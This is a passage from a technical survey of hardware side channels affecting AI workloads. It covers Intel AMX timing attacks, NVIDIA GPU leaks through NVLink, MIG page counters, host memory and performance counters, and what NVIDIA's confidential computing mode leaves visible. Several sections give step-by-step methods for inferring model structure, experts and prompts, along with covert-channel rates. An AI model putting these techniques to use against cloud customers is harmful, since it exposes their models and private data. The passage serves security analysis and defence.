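Suppose a layer has the weights 5, 0, 3 and 0. The attacker sends a random pattern of ones and zeros, then the opposite pattern. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) requires two multiplications of nonzero numbers and its opposite, (0, 1, 0, 1), requires none, so the first takes longer. The attacker keeps the slower input from each pair and discards pairs that take about equally long. Four of the eight possible pairs differ in timing. In those four, the slower input always has a 1 where the weights are 5 and 3, but has a 1 only half the time at each of the other two positions, so the attacker concludes that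 the weights at those two positions are zero.

Dizani and colleagues tested this on one network with a single layer and 64 weights. After five minutes, they had classified 60% of the weights correctly as zero or nonzero, and after 50 minutes, all of them. At that rate, classifying the weights in the 4,096 by 4,096 layer from the first section would take about 25 years, and the attacker would still not know the values of the nonzero weights. The result shows that AMX timing depends on the weights, but the attack is still far from being able to copy a model.

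The leak may be more useful for learning about data than about weights. *FeatureBleed* (2026) uses the same dependence on zeros to infer private attributes of records that an AI system retrieves to answer a request. It also reports a weaker effect on NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

### Why the usual CPU defences miss the cause

Most existing defences against timing attacks act on other parts of the processor. Cache partitioning gives programs separate portions of the cache, but the matrix instruction works on registers. Turning off hyperthreading prevents two programs from running on a core at the same time, but they still take turns, and the power state carries over from one turn to the next.

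Fixes for speculative-execution attacks restrict what a processor does with instructions that it may later discard. They don't protect a model's ordinary use of AMX, which involves no speculation, although a barrier in the flawed code should still stop the Spectre version of the attack. Locking the processor's frequency doesn't help much either, since a timing gap of 9,000 cycles remained even at 800 megahertz.

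Browsers give web pages a coarse clock to hide small timing differences, but AMX can magnify those differences. An attacker times a matrix instruction to run just before the unit would enter a colder state. A 200-cycle delay elsewhere then makes the instruction run after the unit has entered that state, which adds about 11,000 cycles. That is around 5.5 microseconds, enough to show up on Chrome's 5-microsecond clock. Browsers do not currently give web pages access to AMX, so this is a concern for future designs.

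Software that looks for attacks in the processor's performance counters also detects little GATEBLEED activity. Three such detectors recognised 6% to 10% of it, compared with 63% to 100% for five earlier attacks. The attacker only has to wait and run one instruction, which looks much like normal use.

### What the remedies cost

A remedy has to make the delay independent of what the previous program did. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured several ways to do this:

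| Remedy | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit warm | up to 12% | none |
| Hold it in the lightest sleep state | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it in the next sleep state | 5% | 11.1% |
| Make every use start from the coldest state | none | 35% |
| Reset it at each context switch, fewer than 10 per second | under 2% | under 2% |
| Reset it at each context switch, about 1,000 per second | 11.6% | 30% |

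Keeping the unit warm is the most complete remedy, and software could do this by running a dummy matrix instruction at regular intervals. It should also work against Thor, because Dizani and colleagues could measure the effect of zeros clearly only in the cold states. But makers are unlikely to give up power gating everywhere, because it saves up to 32.8% of energy on some accelerators, according to a study that Kalyanapu and colleagues cite.

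The fixed wake-up delay would probably slow a real neural network by far more than 35%. A matrix instruction takes about 50 cycles when the unit is warm and 20,000 when fully cold. A program that runs thousands of these instructions in succession would slow down several hundredfold if each had to wait that long. The 35% figure presumably comes from a program that uses AMX only occasionally.

A context switch happens when the operating system switches a core from one program to another. If the unit powers down at each switch, it is always off when the next program starts, so its timing doesn't reveal whether the previous program used it. Kalyanapu and colleagues recommend this remedy because most servers switch programs rarely enough to keep the overhead low. It stops the attacks on models from a shared core, but not the magnifier or the remote leak, which don't depend on a context switch.

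It is less clear whether operators can adopt it today. The 2025 paper suggests that an operating system could use an existing instruction that releases the tile registers, but the 2026 version states that software alone cannot control the unit's power states. A patch by Bae (2022) lets Linux clear leftover AMX data before a core enters deep sleep, but it was meant to save power and doesn't act at every context switch.

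### Intel's response

The researchers reported GATEBLEED to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Thor in May 2024. They write that Intel confirmed both sets of findings and completed a security investigation of the AMX power states. One GATEBLEED author worked at Intel, and Intel Labs helped fund the research.

Intel does not appear to have published a response specific to either attack. None of the security announcements it listed from October 2024 to September 2025 concerned AMX timing. In May 2026, neither paper was on Intel's list of outside research that it considered to need no additional mitigation.

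The only fix to reach customers was Lenovo's June 2024 server firmware update, which removed the deepest power states. The researchers describe this effect as inadvertent in their letter. The update weakens the remote attack, but local attacks on models remain possible, and Thor still worked with the update installed. In NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025), co-author Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz calls GATEBLEED a proof of concept and says that an effective remedy requires redesigned hardware, which will take years to reach new processors.

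Intel is generally less concerned about side channels. Writing for the company in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026) calls side-channel vulnerabilities "frequently impractical in real world threat models". When other researchers showed that a cloud host could infer data from Intel's confidential virtual machines, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded that software could prevent the attack by following the company's side-channel guidance. That guidance includes constant-time programming, in which a program does the same work whatever the secret is. NC State's project page notes that constant-time programming doesn't stop the expert-routing attack. Running every expert for every input would hide which ones the model chose, but a model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts would take up to eight times as long to run.

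## NVIDIA GPUs shared between cloud customers

Most published evidence on leaks between users of data-centre accelerators comes from NVIDIA's GPUs. Researchers can rent these GPUs from many providers and write low-level programs for them, which is harder with custom accelerators. The results are therefore the best available guide to what one customer could learn about another in the same data centre, although some depend on features specific to NVIDIA's chips.

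### How customers come to share

A server often holds several GPUs, and a provider can rent them to different customers. Each customer then has whole GPUs, but all the GPUs still share the server's main memory, and many servers also connect them directly through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

Customers can also share a single GPU. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip. With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), the hardware divides the chip into instances, each with its own computing units, memory and part of the level-2 (L2) cache.

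Time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the GPU, exposes a neighbour most directly. A spy program can repeatedly time a short calculation, and the gaps between its turns show how long the GPU spent on other programs. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) built a side-channel attack on this scheduling. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to tell which of two approval rules an AI agent was following, though the probing roughly tripled the agent's median response time. Programs in separate MIG instances don't take turns with each other, but programs inside one instance still do.

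Giving each customer a separate virtual machine doesn't remove the leak if the machines share a GPU. Jin, Guo and Zhang carried out two attacks between virtual machines by probing the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent conversions from a program's memory addresses to physical ones.

### Delays and counters on NVLink

Customers with separate GPUs can still slow each other down on the link between the GPUs. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) ran a spy program that repeatedly copied 256 bytes, the most one NVLink packet carries, from one GPU to another and timed each copy. The copy took longer whenever another program was using the same link. Even a competing transfer of 4 bytes could add more than 10% to the copy time.

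The link also leaks information through performance counters, which count the bytes that cross it. Some of NVIDIA's counters cover only a program's own traffic, but the "total" counters include every program's. The spy could read these totals to see the size, direction and timing of another program's transfers.

Zhang and colleagues used both signals to identify which of 18 applications a neighbour was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training. The researchers recorded each application 50 times, trained classifiers on four fifths of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best F1 scores, which combine the share of identifications that were correct with the share of each application's recordings that were correctly identified. The DGX-1 is an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, and the Google Cloud machine had eight of the newer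 V100s.

| GPUs the victim used | Google, delays only | Google, delays and counters | DGX-1, delays only | DGX-1, delays and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 89.2% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| 8 | 73.4% | 85.4% | 82.3% | 90.9% |

Blocking the counters would therefore have made little difference on Google's machine when the victim used two GPUs, but a larger one when it used eight. The attack identifies applications from a known list. It can distinguish a neighbour training ResNet-50 from one training AlexNet, both well-known image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues left recovering an unknown model's layers to future work.

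They also tested whether the link leaks between virtual machines. The victim used two GPUs to render one of 50 cartoon characters in Blender, a 3D graphics program, while the spy read the counters on a third GPU in another virtual machine. The victim's data never crossed the link to that third GPU, but the counters there still showed a matching pattern, and the spy identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6%. Timing didn't work between virtual machines because the spy could not create contention with the victim.

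Zhang and colleagues rented one four-GPU machine from Google and created both virtual machines inside it, so they did not show that Google places two customers on GPUs with a live link between them. The P100 and V100 are also old, and the researchers did not test NVSwitch, the switch that connects the GPUs in many later servers.

### Page migration across MIG partitions

MIG separates computing units and memory, but *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that instances still share smaller parts. The paper studied the GH200, which combines an NVIDIA GPU and a CPU in one module. The GPU can work directly on data in the CPU's memory, and the system moves the pages the GPU uses most into the GPU's own, faster memory.

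To decide which pages to move, the chip has 256 counters, each covering a region of 2 megabytes. After 256 accesses to a region, the chip asks the driver, the software that manages the GPU, to move the 64-kilobyte page that the program last accessed. All MIG instances draw on the same 256 counters. A spy can exploit this in three steps:

1. The spy accesses one of its own pages 254 times, just short of the threshold.
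2. It waits. If a neighbour accesses enough regions that use the same group of counters, the chip reassigns the spy's counter and loses the count.
3. The spy makes two more accesses. If the page doesn't move, a neighbour has probably been active.

The driver provides a second signal. It serves all the instances and handles each migration in stages, so other work can delay a migration. On an idle machine, the spy can access a page 20 to 30 more times before its migration finishes, and activity in another instance raises that number.

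Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the driver's delays to distinguish 20 small language models with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained a classifier on a research testbed and tested it on a commercial provider's machine with a different driver version. They also identified programs that used only the CPU, with about 89% accuracy among 25 candidates, because memory management on the CPU also delays migrations.

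They then estimated how many tokens Google's Gemma 3 1B had processed, counting the prompt and the answer together. This model has about a billion parameters and takes longer as the number of tokens grows. The spy watched for the burst of driver activity when the victim's job ended and used a linear fit to convert its timing into a token count. Across 20 prompts, the fit accounted for 92% of the variation in token counts (R² = 0.92), with a mean error of 4.6 tokens.

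A commercial service would be much harder to measure than the victim in this test, which handled one request at a time and shut down its GPU process afterwards. A busy service processes many requests together and keeps the model loaded. The test recordings also seem to have been new runs of the same 20 prompts the spy had profiled, so the error could be larger for other prompts.

MIG's cache partitioning has a weakness too. Each instance has its own slices of L2 cache, and NVIDIA's documentation treats MIG as a foundation of its confidential computing. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) attacked this partitioning with memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, information still leaks across the partitions when programs use these instructions. They also cite earlier work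 that found that MIG instances share the last level of the TLB. MIG removes a lot of contention, but a customer can't assume that it separates every part of the chip.

### Main memory as the meeting point

Even GPUs with no link between them can leak information through the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a spy program on one GPU to time repeated reads of its own data in main memory. The reads slowed when a model on another GPU wrote to memory through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles requests for one part of the memory.

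The signal depends mainly on how many different pages the victim writes to. The server has to translate each address a GPU uses, and the translation tables are in main memory. Writing to many pages requires many lookups, which appear to compete with the spy's reads. At a constant 4 gigabytes per second, writes to a small region hardly affected the spy, while writes across a large one were easy to detect. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues switched off address translation and returned when they switched it back on.

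The spy inferred the length of a language model's answers from how long its reads stayed slow. Its estimates ranked the answers by length with a correlation of 0.99 when the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, but only 0.71 to 0.80 when the model's output determined when each answer ended. The spy failed to separate the requests in three of nine new test runs on the larger models. The attack also required requests to arrive at least a couple of seconds apart.

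A short answer can also reveal that the model refused a request. On one small model, the spy distinguished refusals from normal answers with 95.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The method failed on Mistral-7B, which refused only 2 of 22 forbidden prompts and took about as long to refuse as to answer.

All the models that leaked used a setting meant for GPUs with too little memory, which kept some of the models' weights in main memory and produced a steady flow of writes. Song and colleagues also tested a widely used production setup, the vLLM server with LMCache, which moves only saved intermediate results to main memory. Its writes came in short bursts, and the spy did no better than chance in any of four configurations. Customers who split a large model between a GPU and main memory to save money therefore have more reason to worry than those whose model fits on the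 GPU.

### What a cooperating sender could move

All of these shared parts can also carry a covert channel. On NVLink, the sender copies data to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0, while the receiver times its own copies. Zhang and colleagues reached 70.59 kilobits per second on Google's machine, with 4.78% of the bits wrong.

That is fast compared with the 50 bits per second of Apple's Neural Engine, but still slow for stealing a large model. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so at 70 kilobits per second it takes

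8,000,000,000,000 / 70,000 ≈ 114 million seconds

or about 3.6 years, before any repeats to correct errors.

Other GPU channels have been much faster. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues sent data at 3.95 megabytes per second between two GPUs in a DGX-1 by competing for space in one GPU's L2 cache. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take just under three days.

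| Channel | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 20 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Page counters across MIG | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years |
| Delays on NVLink | 70,590 | 0.004 seconds | 3.6 years |
| L2 cache of another GPU | 31.6 million | 0.000008 seconds | 2.9 days |

Every channel in the table is fast enough to send an encryption key. NVLink would also be fast enough to send the small sets of extra weights that companies train to adapt a public model, since 100 megabytes would take about three hours. Any covert channel requires a program that can already read the data, and a thief with such a program who wanted a full model would probably look for an ordinary network connection first.

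### Counters that give away the experts

Performance counters are a kind of telemetry, the measurements that hardware reports about its own activity. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used these counters to infer what people had asked a mixture-of-experts model. They ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. Each mixture-of-experts layer in that model has 64 experts and sends every token to six of them.

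The experts are all the same size, which would defeat the timing attack on Intel's matrix unit. But when a GPU processes a prompt, it starts more threads, or parallel strands of work, for an expert that receives more tokens. NVIDIA's profiling tool reports these threads, and their number correlated with the experts' true loads at 0.993.

Tokens from prompts about different illnesses go to different mixes of experts. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on 8,000 synthetic health records, and it picked the right illness out of 116 in 99.8% of cases. Those prompts all followed a short, fixed template. For free text, accuracy was 57% to 69% even when the classifier had the exact load on each expert instead of measurements, though guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

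The loads don't show which experts handled which word. To reconstruct an answer, the spy has to find the experts for each new token, and Ding and colleagues did this through the TLB:

1. The spy reads 4 gigabytes of its own data, which pushes the victim's entries out of the TLB.
2. The victim's model generates one token and loads entries for the experts it uses.
3. The spy reads one weight from each expert's area of memory. A quick read means that the victim has just used that area.

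The attack identified the active experts with 94.3% accuracy. The errors came mostly from neighbouring experts that share a TLB entry. For example, when the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, expert 61 also appeared active. From the sequences of active experts, the attack recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the model's answers. Ding and colleagues first had to learn which experts go with which tokens, and this took 54 to 75 hours of computing for each of three collections of text.

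The TLB attack would be difficult to use against another cloud customer. The spy has to read the same areas of memory as the victim, so Ding and colleagues assume that both use a shared copy of the model software, which separate customers wouldn't normally do. The attack's accuracy also fell to 68% when three other programs were running the same model.

### Who can read the counters

Ding and colleagues write that the profiling tool needs no administrator rights, but on current systems it does by default. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* help page, recent drivers can switch off counter access for regular users, a change that followed a security notice about earlier research on GPU side channels. NVIDIA warns that users without administrator rights can't profile programs at all in this restricted mode.

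The default restriction protects users of the same machine from each other, but it offers less protection in a cloud, where customers are usually administrators of their own virtual machines. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a March 2026 guide from the GPU cloud provider Crusoe, explains how customers can lift the restriction. Lifting it is reasonable for a customer who wants to tune software on a GPU that nobody else uses. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that major clouds also let customers install any driver version, so an attacker could choose an older one without the restriction.

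Whether one customer can spy on another through performance counters depends largely on whose activity the counters record. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, MIG keeps separate counters for each instance, so a spy in one instance can't read its neighbour's. The "total" counters on the V100's links had no such separation.

### NVIDIA's reply

Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported PAGE404 to NVIDIA, which acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. NVIDIA's reasons were that the leak is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink.

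The first reason is fair, judging by the published results, in which the spy learned which model was running and roughly how much text it handled, but not what the text said. Whether that leak matters depends on the customer. The second reason doesn't apply to this attack, because the spy and the victim share the page counters and the driver, not a link. It applies better to NVBleed, since Zhang and colleagues' attack between virtual machines can't happen if providers never rent linked GPUs to different customers.

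The providers' placement rules are therefore decisive, but the researchers say little about them. Zhang and colleagues report no response from Google. Ding and colleagues reported MoEcho's hardware leaks to NVIDIA but don't mention a reply.

### What the remedies cost

Renting a whole server to one customer stops every leak in this section between customers. Leaks between that customer's own users would remain. It is also expensive, because a customer who needs two GPUs in an eight-GPU server has to pay for all eight unless the provider absorbs the cost of the idle ones.

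A less demanding measure is to place customers on separate memory controllers. In a server with two processors, Song and colleagues found that a victim on the same controller lengthened the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on the other controller. The provider loses some freedom in placing jobs, and nobody has measured the effect of this loss. The victim can also protect itself by always writing to a region of at least 256 megabytes, so that light and heavy use look alike. The spy then did no better than guessing, but this defense constantly uses memory bandwidth.

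Restricting the counters takes a useful tool away from customers and does not stop programs from measuring delays. Zhang and colleagues identified the Blender character with an F1 score of over 83% from timing alone when both programs ran in one virtual machine. Limiting the counters to one reading per second still left the score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. Making the clock coarser is also an incomplete defence, because a program can build a substitute timer.

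Reserving a share of the link's capacity for each customer would address the cause of the leakage, because one customer's transfers couldn't then delay another's. But NVLink hardware doesn't support the flexible partitioning that researchers have proposed for single GPUs, and a fixed share would go unused whenever its customer was idle.

The page counters on the GH200 need a similar change. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each MIG instance its own counters and isolating the driver's work for each instance. With MIG's maximum of seven instances, each would have about 36 of the 256 counters, and programs that use a lot of main memory might run more slowly. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software already gives each customer a separate driver, but it doesn't support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Even with separate drivers, the delays could reappear in the software that coordinates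 them.

### Which leaks custom accelerators could share

When two customers' data crosses the same link, one customer's traffic can slow the other's unless the hardware reserves capacity for each. This isn't specific to NVIDIA, and Zhang and colleagues expect that other multi-accelerator systems may leak in the same way. Custom accelerators often run on a fixed schedule, so their transfers may form an even more regular pattern than a GPU's.

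The leak through main memory should also affect custom accelerators, though nobody has yet tested this. Song and colleagues produced the same slowdown with an ordinary CPU program in place of the victim's GPU, which suggests that the kind of chip matters little. To leak this way, a custom accelerator would have to write steadily to main memory and share a memory controller with the spy.

PAGE404 is more closely tied to NVIDIA's design, because it needs a chip that counts accesses and moves pages automatically. NVBleed's counters and the attacks on MIG's cache are also closely tied to that design. Another maker's chips may have similar features with similar faults, but the NVIDIA results can't show whether they do.

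MoEcho describes leakage that depends on both the model and the system running it. A mixture-of-experts model does different work for different inputs on any chip. Whether a neighbour can see the pattern depends on the chip's counters and caches, and on how the software runs the experts. Padding every expert's work to the same size in software would hide the loads on any maker's chip, but it would waste computation.

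## NVIDIA's confidential computing: what encryption leaves visible

A customer who rents a whole server does not share it with other customers, but the provider still controls the machine and could copy the model from memory. To prevent this, NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper data-centre GPUs and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The mode encrypts data on the routes that the provider could tap and blocks the provider's software from reading the GPU's memory. Because the provider can no longer copy the model directly, it would have more reason to try side channels.

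### Two attacks from before confidential GPUs

In the Hermes attack of 2021, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tapped the PCIe link, the standard connection between a computer's CPU and its GPU. The weights crossed this link unencrypted, along with the commands that tell the GPU which operations to run. The researchers worked out the format of the commands and rebuilt whole networks that were as accurate as the originals. This was closer to wiretapping than to a side-channel attack, because the researchers read the data itself, and encrypting the link prevents that.

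Encryption does less against an attack that Hua, Zhang and Suh had published in 2018. They studied an accelerator that encrypts everything in its off-chip memory. The observer sees only the address of each access and whether the chip is reading or writing, and can still work out the structure of an image-processing network:

1. The observer gives the accelerator an input and records its memory accesses in order.
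2. The observer divides the record into layers at the reads from recently written addresses, as the first section described.
3. Within each layer, the addresses fall into three regions, which hold the input, the weights and the output.
4. The range of addresses in each region gives its size.
5. The observer lists the layer shapes that fit all three sizes.

For a convolution with square images and square filters, the sizes are

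input = W² × D

output = V² × E

weights = F² × D × E

where W and V are the widths of the input and output images, D and E are their numbers of channels, and F is the width of a filter. Suppose the three regions hold 16,384, 32,768 and 4,608 numbers. Fifteen combinations of whole numbers solve the equations. An ordinary convolution doesn't enlarge the image or leave gaps between filter positions, and only six of the fifteen meet both conditions:

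| Input | Output | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128, 1 channel | 128 × 128, 2 channels | 48 × 48 |
| 128 × 128, 1 channel | 64 × 64, 8 channels | 24 × 24 |
| 128 × 128, 1 channel | 32 × 32, 32 channels | 12 × 12 |
| 64 × 64, 4 channels | 64 × 64, 8 channels | 12 × 12 |
| 64 × 64, 4 channels | 32 × 32, 32 channels | 6 × 6 |
| 32 × 32, 16 channels | 32 × 32, 32 channels | 3 × 3 |

An observer who works forward from the first layer knows the shape of each layer's input, because it is the previous layer's output. If that input is 32 by 32 with 16 channels, only the last row is possible. Where several shapes remain, the observer can rule some out using the time the layer takes. Hua, Zhang and Suh also found that accelerators which skip zeros when accessing memory leak information about the weights themselves.

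To stop this attack, a designer has to disguise the memory addresses or put the memory where nobody can observe them. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have their main memory inside the chip package, where such an observer cannot reach it.

### How the confidential mode works

The GPU can't protect a workload by itself. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never has. The CPU must support either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). NVIDIA keeps many details of the GPU's side secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together from patents, open driver code and experiments on an H100, a Hopper GPU:

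1. The GPU starts up with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a firewall closes off its memory and most of its control registers.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU signs an attestation report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. A verifier compares these with reference values from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates.
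4. If the report is in order, the customer can let programs use the GPU.
5. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the provider can also read. The GPU fetches it, decrypts it into its protected memory and starts work.

Each message uses a new counter value, so the same data looks different every time it crosses the link. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that an attacker could otherwise learn something from repeated messages.

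The GPU's own memory has no such encryption. Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must be unencrypted there for the GPU to process them, so the firewall and the package protect them instead. Descriptions of the technology are often unclear about this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), for instance, describes data as encrypted in GPU memory too.

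| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's own memory | Access restricted only | Access restricted only |
| Links between GPUs | Access restricted only | Encrypted |

The last row shows the main difference between the generations. NVIDIA left the traffic between Hopper GPUs unencrypted for speed. Instead, it assigns all eight GPUs in a server to a single virtual machine, which keeps other customers off the links. Someone who can tap the links or the switches between them could still read actual data from the model, as in the Hermes attack.

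Blackwell can also encrypt the PCIe link directly, without a staging buffer, if the CPU supports it. Linux gained initial support for this only in February 2026, and Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell server still used staging buffers in June.

Confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so customers don't compete for the parts inside a GPU. It also disables the performance counters that the MoEcho attack used to identify experts. Developers can choose a variant that encrypts traffic but leaves the counters on, and the attestation report shows which variant is active. The mode also restricts precise timers, but Asad and Grunseid could still time their programs with another clock on the GPU.

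### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without the confidential mode on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They measured speed and assumed the mode was secure.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Text generation on one GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Large mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
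| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Text generation on one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |

The calculations hardly slow down, because the GPU works on unencrypted numbers in its own memory. But each time the CPU sends work to the GPU, the transfer takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In one test, the serving software did this about 185 times for every step of output, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many operations into one transfer. Encrypting the links between GPUs reduces the links' capacity by 10% to 18%, and this loss is harder to avoid because training uses them constantly.

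Well-tuned services therefore have little reason to leave the protection off. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% used some form of confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it.

### What the provider's software can still see

Gu and colleagues took the position of a provider that controls all the software outside the virtual machine, and examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100. Most messages had encrypted contents, but a good deal of information about the messages was left unencrypted.

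Commands to the GPU's control processor, for example, had encrypted contents but readable headers. The headers show when the driver sends a command, where it sits in the queue and how many blocks it fills. Gu and colleagues found that the number of blocks identifies a multi-block command with high accuracy. The provider can also see when the GPU wipes memory that a program has released, because NVIDIA signs the wipe commands but doesn't encrypt them.

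Timing was a cruder signal, which let an observer tell large transfers from small ones but not much more. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the control processor over the lifetime of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about equally long because the fixed overhead of each request accounted for most of the time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

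The firewall around the control registers has small gaps too. Gu and colleagues tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value, compared with only 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those 1,042 positions contain.

Gu and colleagues did not recover a model or a prompt from any of this. They also couldn't examine the most important traffic, which carries weights, prompts and programs, because it reaches the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and the relevant CUDA code is closed-source. They could only reason about how CUDA ought to protect this data, and they list its actual security as unknown.

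Even perfect encryption would not hide the amount of data transferred. On this link, the encrypted data is as long as the original, and the driver splits large transfers into pieces of a fixed size. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200, they counted 17,505 pieces of about 517 kilobytes each.

The 4,096 by 4,096 layer from the first section takes up 33.6 million bytes at two bytes per weight, and widening it to 5,120 outputs brings it to 41.9 million. If the driver splits data on its way to the GPU the same way, the narrow layer would cross in about 65 pieces and the wide one in about 81. A provider that counted pieces while a model loaded could work out the size of each layer, as long as the software copied the layers one at a time. If the software merged them into one long transfer, the provider could learn only their total size.

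Text generation also produces a visible pattern of transfers, because the serving software usually copies the chosen tokens back to the CPU through the staging buffer after each step. A provider could probably count these copies to estimate the length of an answer, at least on a server that handles one request at a time. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation among six open problems for confidential computing.

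For the traffic they studied, Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and either making every request take the same time or adding random delays. Encrypting a header adds little overhead because it is short. Making every request take the same time adds more, since small requests would have to take as long as large ones. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, which has since added separate keys for memory wiping to its driver, but the key that could encrypt the commands is still unused.

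### What the supply current shows

A provider can also measure a GPU's electricity use without running software on the server. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around a power cable of an NVIDIA H200, another Hopper GPU, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. At different times, the GPU trained a small language model with 168 million weights, used it to process prompts or generate text, did unrelated calculations or sat idle.

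Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of prompt reading, text generation and idle time, then used it to flag any five-second stretch that looked different. It flagged every stretch of ordinary training, though the recordings used to fit it contained no training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation stretches on a separate test day. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between periods of text generation, usually within about three seconds.

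The current also differs between reading a prompt and generating text, because reading keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy while generating mostly keeps its memory busy. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings used to fit the detector, the detector flagged all of it as unfamiliar. Someone measuring the cable's current might therefore see when a long prompt arrives and how long the answer takes, although five-second windows are too coarse for short requests.

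The confidential mode should do little to hide this signal, because it encrypts data without changing the arithmetic. In one of Asad and Grunseid's comparisons, a B200 averaged 686 watts without the mode and 672 watts with it, at nearly the same speed. Similar averages don't prove that the finer pattern survives, but NVIDIA describes nothing in the mode that would smooth it out.

Kimpson's results show what kind of work the GPU was doing but not its content, and they come from one GPU and one small model. Even in that setting, recognition is fragile. A detector fitted to a few minutes of data from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. A commercial GPU that handles many requests at once would give a more mixed signal.

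Kimpson wants the leak to exist because international agreements might one day limit AI training, and inspectors could use a current probe to check that a data centre is doing only the work it has declared. They could do this without trusting the operator's software or reading any customer's data. If NVIDIA smoothed out the current to protect customers, inspectors would lose this tool.

### Which attacks the makers exclude

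Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's mode is meant to withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but not denial of service or "sophisticated physical attacks". They don't define the difference between basic and sophisticated. Gu and colleagues give one example of an excluded attack, opening the chip package to probe the connections inside.

NVIDIA's section on side channels covers only the baseboard management controller and a debugging port, which are ways into the machine rather than side channels in the sense used here. A separate passage covers performance counters. Power draw, electromagnetic emissions and the timing of encrypted traffic don't come up, so a customer can't tell whether NVIDIA counts them as sophisticated physical attacks or didn't consider them. Confidential-computing mode limits the management controller to anonymous data on the card's health,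 but Nertney and Mandakolathur don't specify whether that includes its power use.

NVIDIA is more definite about interposers, devices that sit between two parts of a computer and record the data passing between them. One of its stated goals is that interposers on the PCIe link or on the CPU's main memory must not leak data or code. NVIDIA controls the encryption on the link but depends on Intel and AMD to encrypt main memory.

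In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that this second protection fails. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The interposer records only encrypted data, but Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt main memory without a changing counter, so the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Nertney and Mandakolathur call this property unacceptable on NVIDIA's link. On the memory modules, it let the researchers match encrypted values to known ones and eventually recover the secret keys the processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

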